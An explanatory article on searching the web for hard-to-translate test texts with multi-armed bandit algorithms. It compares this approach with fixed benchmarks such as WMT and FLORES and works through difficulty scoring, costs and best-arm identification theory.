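# Finding hard test examples with multi-armed bandits, compared with fixed benchmarks such as WMT and FLORES

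## What makes a test text hard, and what it costs to find out

A benchmark is a set of test inputs and a method for scoring a model's outputs. In machine translation, the inputs are texts in one language, and the scores rate the translations. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning their makers choose the texts before any evaluation and every model gets the same ones. An alternative is to search for texts that current models translate badly and build the test set from those. Each step of this search costs money, because the direct way to learn how badly a model translates a text is to run the model and score the output. The web has far more text than anyone could afford to score. Multi-armed bandit algorithms are rules for allocating a limited number of trials among options whose value is unknown at the start. In a search for hard texts, the options are subject areas and the trials are scored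 translations.

*Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) applied these algorithms to translation from English. Its 2026 revision, retitled *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, added a second task, answering factual questions.

### Why ordinary texts stop being useful

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably separate them. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied showed saturation.

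*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the AI company Cohere's latest translation model, still in training, translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. At that rate, a random hundred documents would on average include fewer than ten that expose a major error, and any comparison between two good systems would depend largely on those few.

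If a benchmark is a valid test, Akhtar and colleagues note, a saturated score may mean that models have solved the task. This wasn't the case for translation in 2025, when the best systems still had trouble with non-standard input and technical terms in specialised tests. Those tests were part of the yearly competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit systems, organisers assemble a new test set, and human annotators rate many of the outputs. For the 2025 edition, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, drew on recent news, social media, speech, fiction and other material, and kept the harder documents where they had enough to choose from.

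FLORES-101, the other standard benchmark, stays the same from year to year. Goyal, Gao and colleagues took 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia and had professionals translate them into 101 languages (*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2021). WMT's texts change every year, but each edition's texts are fixed before the competing systems translate them.

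### Putting a number on difficulty

Xu and colleagues think intuition is a poor guide to which texts are hard for a model to translate. Someone picking hard texts by hand would probably choose scholarly subjects. In the paper's example, Baroque music theory is hard for people, but a model may translate it easily. Concrete masonry sounds plain, but it has specialised and ambiguous terms (a "course" is a row of blocks), and the model has to guess at them if they were missing from its training data. This comparison is an illustration, not a measurement, but the results include a similar case from law. One text explained "battery", the legal term for harmful or offensive physical contact, and the Chinese translation used the word for an electric battery. The translation scored 15 out of 100, although the sentence is easy for an English speaker to read.

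So Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by what models actually do. Let $M$ be a set of translation models and $s$ a source text. Each model $m$ produces a translation $m(s)$, and an automatic scorer $q$ rates that translation from 0 to 100. The difficulty score of the text is

$$d(s) = 100 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} q(s, m(s)).$$

If three models score 90, 80 and 40 on a text, their average quality is 70 and the text's difficulty is 100 − 70 = 30. Difficulty is something like an error score, where higher means harder.

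Under this definition, difficulty depends on the models in $M$. A text that is hard for one system but easy for the others gets a middling score, and a text that is hard for this year's models may be easy for next year's. Length also affects difficulty, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer text, so Xu and colleagues keep their texts to between 20 and 40 words.

The scorer $q$ is a quality estimator, which rates a translation without a human translation to compare it with. Searching the web for test texts requires this because nobody has translated them beforehand. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced GEMBA, a widely used prompt that asks a general-purpose language model to rate a translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). On WMT data from 2022, with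 GPT-4 as the scoring model and no reference translations, GEMBA agreed with the human ranking for 87.6% of pairs of translation systems.

GEMBA is coarser on single texts. About 60% of the scores in that experiment were exactly 95, so it often gave two translations the same score. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found that the choice of scoring model also matters for translations from Pali. Xu and colleagues use their own GEMBA-style prompt with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tell the model to list the errors briefly before it gives a score, and they define points on the scale, with 95 as excellent, 80 as very good, 60 as fair and 40 as poor.

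Google's MetricX does the same job with a regression model, which is trained to output a number directly. For the 2025 version, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*) fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 model on human ratings from past WMT competitions. Some of those ratings come from professional translators who mark individual errors, with each minor error generally adding 1 point and each major error 5. A translation with one major and two minor errors would get a 7. Lower is better on this scale, so such a score already measures error and doesn't need to be subtracted from 100. The model accepts a source text and a translation, with or without a human reference.

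The same method applies to other tasks that have a suitable scorer. For question answering, a language model writes a question and a short reference answer from a passage. The model under test then answers the question, and a judge with the passage and reference answer marks whether the response contains a factual mistake.

### From five subjects to a scored text

The search needs a list of topics, which are subject labels that can each yield many texts. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues build this list by prompting a language model to split five broad subjects (science, business, law, education and culture) into five narrower subjects each, then to split those again, down to a fifth level. For example, "business" leads to "finance", and "finance" to "corporate finance". Every entry at every level counts as a topic. The prompt requires each label to make sense on its own as a Google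 query, which explains clumsy names such as "Leasehold Estates Tenancy for Years Periodic Tenancy".

Branching five ways at each of five levels gives 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 topics. Xu and colleagues wanted 25 distinct texts from each, so they discarded topics that were too obscure to supply them and kept about 3,200. They report discarding 10%, but the two totals imply closer to 18%.

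To get texts for a topic, the researchers give its label to a Gemini model that can call Google Search. The prompt asks for distinct extracts of roughly 20 to 40 words, each with the address of its source page. The address makes a text traceable, but the model may not have copied the wording exactly. This is probably a small problem for a translation test, because a lightly reworded sentence about property law is still on topic and the models still have to translate it.

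Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 then translate the text into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian, which makes twelve translations per text if every combination counts. The judge scores the translations, and the average score gives the text's difficulty. One draw is the whole sequence, from taking a text to scoring its translations, and the effort of the search is measured in draws.

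One text drawn from the topic "Incarceration Prison vs Jail" explains, in 32 words, a distinction in American law: local authorities run jails, which hold people temporarily, while state or federal agencies run prisons, which hold people for long terms. One system's Czech translation uses *věznice* for both, so it reads, in effect, that prisons are for temporary detention, whereas prisons are for long-term imprisonment. The translation is grammatical and most of its words are right, but it loses the distinction that the text was written to explain. Xu and colleagues call this a critical error and give *vazba* ("custody") as the correct translation of "jail".

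The judge gave the translation 40 out of 100, or "poor" on its scale, so that output has a difficulty of 60. If the other two systems' Czech translations had scored 80 and 90 (invented numbers), the average quality would be 70 and the text's difficulty for Czech would be 30. The real calculation uses the same method with more outputs.

Systems also mistranslated other texts from the topic into other languages. A Chinese translation again used one word for both institutions. A German translation used two words but, in the researchers' reading, swapped them. Both translations scored 40. The topic's average difficulty across all languages and systems was 39.5.

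### Hard topics contain easy texts

A topic with an average of 39.5 can still include many texts that any system can translate. For example, a sentence giving the year a county opened its new prison would fit the topic but need only one of the two troublesome words. Easy topics can likewise include hard texts, such as a sentence with an obscure pun on a page about gardening.

For this reason Xu and colleagues treat a topic as a probability distribution over texts. The difficulty of topic $t$ is the expected difficulty of a text drawn from it:

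$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}[\,d(x) \mid x \sim t\,].$$

Researchers can only estimate $D(t)$ by averaging over the texts they have drawn and scored, and with one or two draws that estimate can be far from the true value.

Suppose, as an invented example, that topic A has a true difficulty of 30 and topic B a true difficulty of 24, and that the scores of single texts in each topic follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Xu and colleagues also use a bell curve for the texts within a topic when they simulate larger searches. If we draw one text from each topic, B will look harder than A about one time in three. Drawing 25 from each and comparing the averages reduces that to less than 2% of the time, but someone has to pay for the extra draws.

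### The price of a draw

Xu and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the cost of finding and judging a text. Search calls cost $35 per thousand, and 25 texts take about three calls, so finding a text costs roughly 0.4 cents. For each translation, the judge reads about 310 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and writes about 595. At the prices they list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judgment costs a little over 0.6 cents, or about 7.6 cents for a text with twelve translations, which is far more than the cost of finding the text.

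For 20,000 requests, the paper's cost summary lists $87 for search, $2 for translation and $15 for quality estimation. But 20,000 quality judgments at the stated token counts and prices would cost about $127, so the summary probably understates the cost of quality estimation, which would be higher than the cost of search.

Scoring everything would mean scoring 25 texts from each of roughly 3,200 topics, or 80,000 texts in all. With twelve translations per text, judging alone would cost about $6,000. A company could afford that, but a university group would find it harder, and the money would cover only one list of topics and one set of models. Xu and colleagues estimate that the internet holds tens of thousands of potential topics, and new models would need new scores. A test set made from the ten hardest topics would use only 250 of the 80,000 texts.

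## The search as a best-arm identification problem

Researchers call the options in a bandit problem "arms", after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Each choice returns one random reward from the chosen arm and no information about the others. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes a trade-off between exploration (trying uncertain arms) and exploitation (choosing arms that have given high rewards so far). Here the arms are topics, and the reward from each draw is the text's difficulty score.

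The 2026 revision by Xu and colleagues defines the task formally. Given a set of topics $T$, a budget of $B$ draws and a number $k$, the search must return the $k$ topics with the highest expected difficulty $D(t)$. It can draw from the topics in any order, and each choice can depend on all the scores so far. The grade for the returned list $\hat{T}$ is its true average difficulty:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \hat{T}} D(t).$$

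Suppose the three hardest topics have difficulties of 40, 30 and 26, which average 32. A search that returns topics with difficulties of 40, 26 and 24 gets a grade of 30, their average. Missing the second-hardest topic lowers the grade by two points, regardless of how the search allocated its draws.

For translation, there are about 3,200 topics, a list of ten and a budget of around 4,500 draws, or about 1.4 draws per topic.

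### Only the final list counts

Bandit theory measures failure in two main ways. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, an inferior treatment harms the patients who receive it, so every choice during the trial matters. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares mainly about the formula it ends up selling.

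Cumulative regret suits the medical trial, because it adds up the shortfall of every draw. Simple regret suits the cosmetics company, because it counts only the shortfall of the final recommendation. Let $\mu^*$ be the mean payoff of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm drawn at step $t$, and $J_n$ the arm recommended after $n$ draws. Then

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n},$$

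where $R_n$ is the cumulative regret and $r_n$ the simple regret.

Someone building a test set is in the cosmetics company's position. A draw from an easy topic takes about as many resources as a draw from a hard one and does no other harm. Take five topics with mean difficulties of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 (divided by 100 because the theory uses payoffs between 0 and 1). One search draws 20 texts from each topic and identifies the hardest. Its cumulative regret is 15 and its simple regret is zero. Another search draws one text from each topic, happens to get a hard one from the 0.30 topic, spends its other 95 draws there and selects that topic. Its cumulative regret is 10.25, but its simple regret is 0.10. The evaluator would prefer the first search, despite its higher cumulative regret.

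Draws from the winning topics do have some value of their own, because those texts can go into the test set. But a test set of 250 texts would account for only about 6% of a budget of 4,500.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that minimizing cumulative regret and minimizing simple regret conflict in the long run. If a rule guarantees that cumulative regret grows no faster than some function $\varepsilon(n)$, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best arm and another arm, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. Under the best rules for cumulative regret, that regret grows logarithmically, so simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $n$, whereas drawing equally from every arm makes it shrink exponentially. A rule with very low cumulative regret rarely goes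 back to arms that look bad, so it is slow to correct its estimate of the best arm if that arm starts with a few unlucky draws.

This result applies to large $n$, though. In the same paper, rules designed for low cumulative regret beat equal allocation when the number of draws was small or moderate. A search with 1.4 draws per topic is certainly not in the large-$n$ range, so the theorem is a weak argument against using such rules here.

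### Fixed budget or fixed confidence

In the fixed-budget setting, the evaluator sets the number of draws, and the algorithm returns the best answer it can find within that limit. In the fixed-confidence setting, the evaluator sets an acceptable chance of error, say 5%, and the algorithm keeps drawing until it can guarantee that the chance of error is no higher than that.

*Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin et al., 2026) describes a standard fixed-confidence method. The method works in rounds with shrinking tolerances, such as 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. In each round, it draws enough from every remaining arm to estimate that arm's mean to within roughly the tolerance, then drops the arms that are clearly behind. Arms far below the best one are dropped early. The total number of draws grows roughly with the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm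 $i$ and the best arm.

Because the gap is squared and inverted, small gaps require many draws. A gap of 0.1 contributes 100 to the sum, and a gap of 0.001 contributes a million. Some translation topics are that close. In Xu and colleagues' results, "Leasehold Estates" has a difficulty of 29.6 and a topic on future interests in property has 29.5, a gap of about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidently identifying the harder topic could take something like a million draws, though people building a test set don't need to know which it is.

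The fixed-budget setting suits this search because an evaluator usually knows how much money is available. But the search has to stop when the money runs out, even if the evidence is not yet good enough.

### Successive Rejects

*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) introduces Successive Rejects, a simple algorithm for the fixed-budget setting. With $K$ arms, the algorithm runs for $K-1$ phases. In each phase, it draws equally from all remaining arms, then drops the one with the lowest average. The last remaining arm is the recommendation.

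The length of the phases matters. By the end of phase $k$, every surviving arm has received

$$n_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\overline{\log}(K)} \cdot \frac{n-K}{K+1-k} \right\rceil$$

draws in total, where $\overline{\log}(K) = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i$. This number rises as arms drop out, so the closest rivals get the most draws.

The difficulty of the problem enters through a complexity term,

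$$H_2 = \max_i \frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the gap between the best arm and the $i$-th best. (For the best arm itself, the formula uses its lead over the runner-up.) $H_2$ is large if one rival is very close or if a great many arms are moderately close. The probability $e_n$ of recommending the wrong arm then satisfies

$$e_n \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{n-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2}\right).$$

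The exponential part comes from the chance that an average over random draws lands far from its true value. The factor in front equals the number of pairs of arms, and it comes from adding up all the ways the best arm could lose to a worse one.

For the five topics above and a budget of 2,000 draws, the calculation looks like this:

| Mean difficulty | Gap | 1/gap² | Rank × 1/gap² | Draws received |
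|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 560 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 200 | 560 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 44 | 133 | 373 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 25 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 11 | 56 | 224 |

The last column applies if the algorithm rejects the topics in the right order, from easiest to hardest. It first draws 224 texts from every topic and drops the topic at 0.10. The other four get 56 more draws each, and the process continues until the final two have 560 each, for a total of 1,997 draws across all five topics.

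The largest entry in the fourth column gives $H_2 = 200$, and $\overline{\log}(5)$ is about 1.78. The bound is therefore

$$10 \times \exp\left(-\frac{1995}{1.78 \times 200}\right) \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7%. With fewer than about 830 draws the bound is above 1, which is no information at all about a probability.

In practice, far fewer than two thousand draws would probably be enough for five topics. The bound can be very loose because it has to hold for any payoffs between 0 and 1, including the noisiest case, where every text scores either 0 or 1. If scores within a topic instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, a search with ten draws from each topic, 50 in all, would pick the wrong topic only about 1.3% of the time.

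### The bound at 3,200 topics

For the full search, $K$ is 3,200 and $n$ is 4,500. The factor in front of the exponential, the number of pairs, is about 5.1 million, and $\overline{\log}(K)$ is about 8.15. $H_2$ depends on gaps that nobody knows exactly, but we can calculate a lower bound. The hardest topic has a measured difficulty of 39.5 and no topic can score below zero, so no gap is larger than 0.395. The easiest topic alone therefore makes $H_2$ at least $3200/0.395^2$, or about 20,500.

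With these numbers the exponential is 0.99, and the bound on the probability of error is about five million. Getting the bound below 4% would take at least 3.1 million draws, almost forty times the 80,000 needed to score every text.

Successive Rejects would also discard 3,041 topics on the evidence of one text each, before drawing a second text from any topic. After one draw from each topic, only 1,300 draws remain, and the formula for $n_k$ gives 1 while at least 160 topics are left.

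A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. Audibert and colleagues also proved a lower bound for payoffs of 0 or 1. Even an algorithm that knows all the means, but not which arm has which, will make errors at a rate of at least about $\exp(-cn/H_2)$ for some arrangement of the arms. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that the extra logarithm of $K$ in the bound is unavoidable for an algorithm that doesn't know the complexity in advance. This logarithm is specific to the fixed-budget setting.

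More recent work has looked for the best error rate on each individual problem. One point of comparison is the best rate available to someone who knows the means and divides the budget among the arms in fixed proportions, which *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) calls the static oracle. But *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) cites several proofs that no single algorithm can reach the ideal rate on every problem. It also finds that methods that discard arms in phases, such as Successive Rejects, do better than the alternatives in numerical tests and have the best guarantees for specific problems. These methods are therefore about as good as exact identification gets, and they offer no assurance at 1.4 draws per topic.

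### Why near-best topics are enough

The bound applies to identifying the single best arm. Xu and colleagues' criterion is less strict, because a slightly easier topic in the list lowers the average difficulty only slightly.

Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, worked out how much this helps. They count a recommendation as a success if its mean is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and they analyse Sequential Halving, a relative of Successive Rejects that drops the worse half of the arms after each round. Let $g(\varepsilon)$ be the number of arms within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The complexity term becomes

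$$H_2(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{g(\varepsilon/2)}\max_{i > g(\varepsilon)} \frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2}.$$

The maximum now excludes every arm that would be an acceptable answer, so arms nearly as good as the best one no longer make the problem harder. The problem is easier still when there are several good arms, because finding any one of them is enough, and the division by $g(\varepsilon/2)$ accounts for this.

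In the five-topic example, a tolerance of 0.10 lowers the complexity from 200 to 133. A tolerance of 0.20 lowers it to 28, because four of the five topics are then acceptable and the search only has to rule out the easiest. Zhao and colleagues consider a simple case with $m$ good arms out of $n$, in which the number of draws scales with $n/m$. If 32 of 3,200 topics are good enough, the search needs about 1/32 as many draws as it would if only one were.

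The search may not have to try every topic. If 1% of topics are acceptable, a random sample of 300 contains at least one about 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues build on this idea with an algorithm for budgets too small to try every arm, which runs Sequential Halving on random subsets of the arms, starting with small subsets and moving to larger ones.

Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, study the extreme case where there are too many arms to try them all. Bounds that sum $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the arms are useless there because the sum is infinite. The difficulty depends instead on how common near-best arms are. They assume that the share of arms within $\varepsilon$ of the best is roughly $\varepsilon^\beta$, so halving $\varepsilon$ halves that share when $\beta = 1$ and cuts it to a sixteenth when $\beta = 4$.

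If $\beta$ is below 2, simple regret can fall as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate for estimating the mean of a single arm, so having infinitely many arms need not slow the rate. Halving the regret then takes four times as many draws. If $\beta$ is above 2, the rate slows to about $n^{-1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 4$ halving the regret takes sixteen times as many draws. Carpentier and Valko also found that a search should try more distinct arms when the goal is one good final answer than when the goal is good payoffs along the way.

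The five hardest translation topics that Xu and colleagues list have difficulties of 39.5, 29.6, 29.5, 21.2 and 21.0. No other topic is close in difficulty to the hardest, prisons and jails, so a search that misses it can't find an equivalent. Further down, the topics are much closer together. If a list of ten included a topic at 20 instead of the one at 39.5, its average difficulty would drop by about two points. Confusing the tenth-hardest topic with the eleventh would probably barely change the average. The theory supports the search fairly well for finding a list of hard topics, but much less well for finding the one extreme outlier.

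The guarantees from Zhao and colleagues and from Carpentier and Valko also apply to a single recommended arm. An evaluator who wants ten topics has to find ten hard ones, and a random sample of 300 would contain only about three of the hardest 32.

### Why greedy rules do well with many arms

A greedy rule always draws from the arm with the highest average so far. With few arms, it can get stuck on a bad one. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 otherwise. There is a 1% chance that, on their first draws, the good arm gives 0 and the bad arm gives 1. The bad arm's average then stays above the good arm's average of 0, so a greedy rule never draws from the good arm again.

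With thousands of arms, this kind of accident matters less. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studied problems where the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of draws. For 4,500 draws that threshold is about 67 arms, and a search over 3,200 topics far exceeds it. In the paper's simulations, a greedy rule that tried each arm once and then followed the highest average beat upper-confidence-bound rules, which give extra credit to arms with few draws.

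Bayati and colleagues call the explanation "free exploration". Suppose a mediocre topic leads because its first text happened to be very hard. The greedy rule draws from it again, the next texts are easier, the average falls, and another topic takes the lead. This repeats until the rule reaches a topic whose average stays high. If there are many good topics, at least one of them is likely to avoid an unlucky start. Meanwhile, an upper-confidence-bound rule keeps drawing from topics that have already done poorly, because there have been too few draws to rule them out.

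These results are for cumulative regret, but the evaluator cares about simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues point out that if the search recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it drew from each, the expected simple regret equals the average regret per draw. A search whose draws are on average 0.05 below the best arm can therefore give a recommendation that is 0.05 below on average. Low cumulative regret thus guarantees a decent recommendation, although it may not be the best one achievable with the same budget. The argument is weaker if the search has a cap on draws per topic, since the cap stops it from concentrating on the topic that looks best.

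Trying each of the 3,200 topics once would use 71% of a budget of 4,500 draws. Bayati and colleagues found that all the rules they simulated did better on a random subset of the arms. For the greedy rule, they used a subset of $T^{2/3}$ arms for $T$ draws, which would be about 270 topics here. This works if no discarded arm is much better than the ones kept. In their simulations, the mean rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any large subset had an arm close to the top. But a random 270 of the 3,200 translation topics would include the one on prisons and jails only about one time in twelve. Epsilon-greedy instead keeps every topic available and starts exploiting before it has tried them all.

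### Hard topics, the hardest text and all topics above a threshold

"Finding the hardest examples" could also mean two other tasks, and they call for different algorithms.

If the goal is to find the single hardest text, the search is an extreme bandit problem, also known as the max-$k$ bandit. In *Extreme bandits* (2014), Carpentier and Valko judge a search by the highest payoff it obtains, $\max_{t \le n} X_{I_t,t}$, compared with the highest expected maximum from playing any single arm. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that a good algorithm should look for the arm with the heaviest tail, meaning the one most prone to very high values, which may not be the arm with the highest mean.

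To take an invented example, suppose topic A has a mean difficulty of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and topic B has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15, both with bell-curve scores. The hardest of 25 texts would score about 40 in A and about 49 in B. B is the better place to look for one spectacular failure, but a test set drawn from A would be ten points harder on average. A single extreme score is also a risky thing to build on, because it may be a mistake by the automatic judge. Xu and colleagues use the mean. (A caption in the 2026 revision mentions an "observed maximum", but the algorithm it describes ranks topics by their average.)

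An evaluator might instead want every topic above some level of difficulty, say 20, however many there are. Ma and colleagues list this thresholding problem among the relatives of best-arm identification, along with finding the top $m$ arms. A few texts would be enough to show that a topic with a true difficulty of 39.5 is above 20, but topics at 19 and 21 need many. In a search for the ten hardest topics, the extra draws should go to topics around tenth place instead. A threshold could suit an evaluator who wants the same standard of difficulty every year, but the size of the test set would then vary, and the set could end up empty if models improved enough.

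### When the arms are models

Most papers that use bandits to evaluate language models search for the best model rather than for hard test examples. The arms are models, prompts or combinations of settings, and each draw tests one of them on another benchmark item. In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, for example, Xie, He and Cao (2026) choose among combinations of model, prompting technique and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Their method often got close to zero simple regret at 1–2% of the cost of testing everything.

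WMT now uses a search of this kind. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat each competing translation system as an arm and each human rating of one of its translations as a draw. Human ratings are expensive, and giving every system the same number of them spends much of the money on systems that have no chance of winning. One of their rules picks systems with probability proportional to 1/rank, so the current leader is twice as likely to be picked as the system in second place and ten times as likely as the one in tenth.

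The sampling rules were tested by replaying 37 WMT evaluations from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. The rankings were scored with a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top systems and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Averaged over different budgets, equal allocation scored 0.924, sampling by rank 0.951 and Successive Rejects 0.949. The organisers of WMT 2026 adopted this kind of dynamic sampling for their live human evaluation.

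Successive Rejects works well here because there are about 15 arms instead of 3,200, and each can receive hundreds of draws instead of one or two. A search over models ranks them on a given set of test items, while a search over topics returns a test set for a given set of models.

An evaluator could first find hard texts and then allocate human ratings among systems, but combining the two steps can bias the comparison. When Zouhar and colleagues put the hardest items first and compared systems by their plain averages, the score for sampling by rank fell from 0.951 to 0.939. Systems with few ratings had been tested only on the hardest items, so they looked worse than they were. Zouhar and colleagues restored the score to 0.951 by estimating each item's difficulty and using those estimates to fill in the missing ratings.

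## The search rules, step by step

Each of Xu and colleagues' search rules records the scores for each topic and, when the budget runs out, returns the $k$ topics with the highest averages. The rules differ only in how they pick the next topic.

### Brute force and greedy search

Brute force picks a topic at random every time and ignores the scores until the end. With 4,500 draws from 3,200 topics, it reaches about 2,400 topics, roughly 1,100 of them exactly once, and misses the other 800 or so. Easy topics get as many draws as hard ones, so most draws go to topics that have no chance of making the final list.

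Greedy search has two stages:

1. Draw one text from every topic.
2. From then on, always draw from the topic with the highest average so far.

The second stage uses the money much better, but it can't start until draw 3,201. A greedy search that stops after 3,000 draws has one score for most topics and no score for the rest. Xu and colleagues also ran a greedy search on only 10% of the topics. This shortens the first stage to about 320 draws, but the search can't return a topic from the other 90%.

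### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy mixes the two stages. At each step:

1. If there are topics with no draws yet, pick one of them at random with probability $\varepsilon$.
2. Otherwise, pick the topic with the highest average, leaving out any topic that has reached the cap.

The first step has to explore because there are no averages to compare yet. Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.7, so about seven draws in ten go to new topics until none are left. After that, the rule is purely greedy.

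This rule differs from standard epsilon-greedy. In the standard version, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) defines it, an exploratory step picks from all $K$ arms, tried or untried, so each arm other than the leader has a probability of $\varepsilon/K$ of being picked at every step. In *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), the standard rule also starts by trying every arm once, which would bring back the 3,200-draw first stage.

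Without that first stage, the standard rule would waste many exploratory draws on repeats. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, about 3,150 of a search's 4,500 draws are exploratory. If those draws can land on any topic, they reach only about 2,000 different topics, compared with 3,150 if each goes to a new one.

The change also reverses the effect of setting $\varepsilon = 1$, which gives a purely random search under the standard rule but the greedy search under Xu and colleagues' rule. Their search visits every topic once and then always picks whichever topic is currently leading.

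For problems with very many arms, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) distinguishes exploration, which means learning more about arms already in play, from "discovery", which means bringing in new ones. These exploratory steps are discovery in that sense. Xu and colleagues' rule also exploits, but it doesn't explore in the narrower sense, since it never returns to a topic just because the first result was unreliable.

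### Twelve draws on six topics

For example, suppose six topics have these true difficulties: leases 30, masonry 24, tax 15, enzymes 12, poetry 10 and harpsichords 8. The search has twelve draws, with at most three per topic, and must return the two hardest topics. By chance, the first text on leases is easy and the first on tax is hard.

| Draw | Type of step | Topic | Score | Topic's new average |
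|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explore | Tax | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | Explore | Harpsichords | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Exploit | Tax | 9 | 20 |
| 4 | Explore | Leases | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | Explore | Masonry | 26 | 26 |
| 6 | Exploit | Masonry | 22 | 24 |
| 7 | Explore | Poetry | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | Explore | Enzymes | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | Exploit | Masonry | 24 | 24 (cap) |
| 10 | Exploit | Tax | 11 | 17 (cap) |
| 11 | Exploit | Enzymes | 4 | 10 |
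| 12 | Exploit | Leases | 38 | 25 |

The search corrects its mistake about tax quickly. Tax leads after the first draw, so it gets another one, and its average drops from 31 to 20. The mistake about leases lasts much longer. Leases has an average of 12 after draw 4, and the search doesn't draw from it again until draw 12, when every topic with a higher average has either hit the cap or dropped below 12. The second text on leases scores 38, which raises the average to 25, and the search correctly returns leases and masonry.

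With a budget of eleven draws, the search would have returned masonry and tax. With no cap, it would almost certainly never have gone back to leases, however large the budget. Masonry's average and true difficulty are both 24, so further draws would keep its average near 24, far above the 12 at which the search would go back to leases. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) also points out that a plain greedy search can get stuck in this way.

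The standard epsilon-greedy rule gives some protection against this. With six topics, each step would have about a 12% chance of exploring leases, so the search would probably return to that topic within ten or so steps. With 3,200 topics, it would explore any given topic about once in 4,600 steps, which is longer than the whole search, so Xu and colleagues' rule loses very little by leaving this protection out.

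The search will still miss some hard topics. Suppose that topics have an average difficulty of 12 with a standard deviation of 5, and that texts within a topic vary with a standard deviation of 10. About 39% of first texts then score above 15. By draw 4,500, that is around 1,240 topics. Each needs at least one more draw, and many would need several, before the search draws again from a topic with an average of 15. Only about 1,350 draws are available for this, so the search would run out of draws first. A topic with a true difficulty of 30 has about a one in fifteen chance of starting with a text at 15 or below, and the search would then miss it.

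*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with a similar problem for single prompts. A model's output varies between runs, so a prompt that sometimes causes a failure may not do so in the first few. The method ranks the prompts with no failures so far, using their early results and a numerical representation of each prompt, and gives the highest-ranked ones more runs. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, this made better use of a limited budget for finding hidden failures. A topic search could do something similar if it had evidence of a topic's difficulty besides the scores of that topic's texts.

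### What the cap does

In the example, the topic of leases got its second draw because of the cap. In the full search, the cap matters mainly because the evaluator wants to find ten topics, but a greedy rule is designed to find only one.

Suppose there is no cap and the search has found the topic on prisons and jails, with an average of 39.5. Another topic gets a draw only if its average is higher, so the search spends almost all its remaining budget, over a thousand draws, on confirming that this topic ranks first. The other nine places on the list go to topics that have had hardly any draws. Their averages are a little below 39.5, and most of them have had one or two unusually hard texts.

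If draws per topic are capped, the search stops drawing from the leading topic once it reaches the limit, then moves to the next topic and continues down the list. A capped topic keeps its average and its place in the final ranking.

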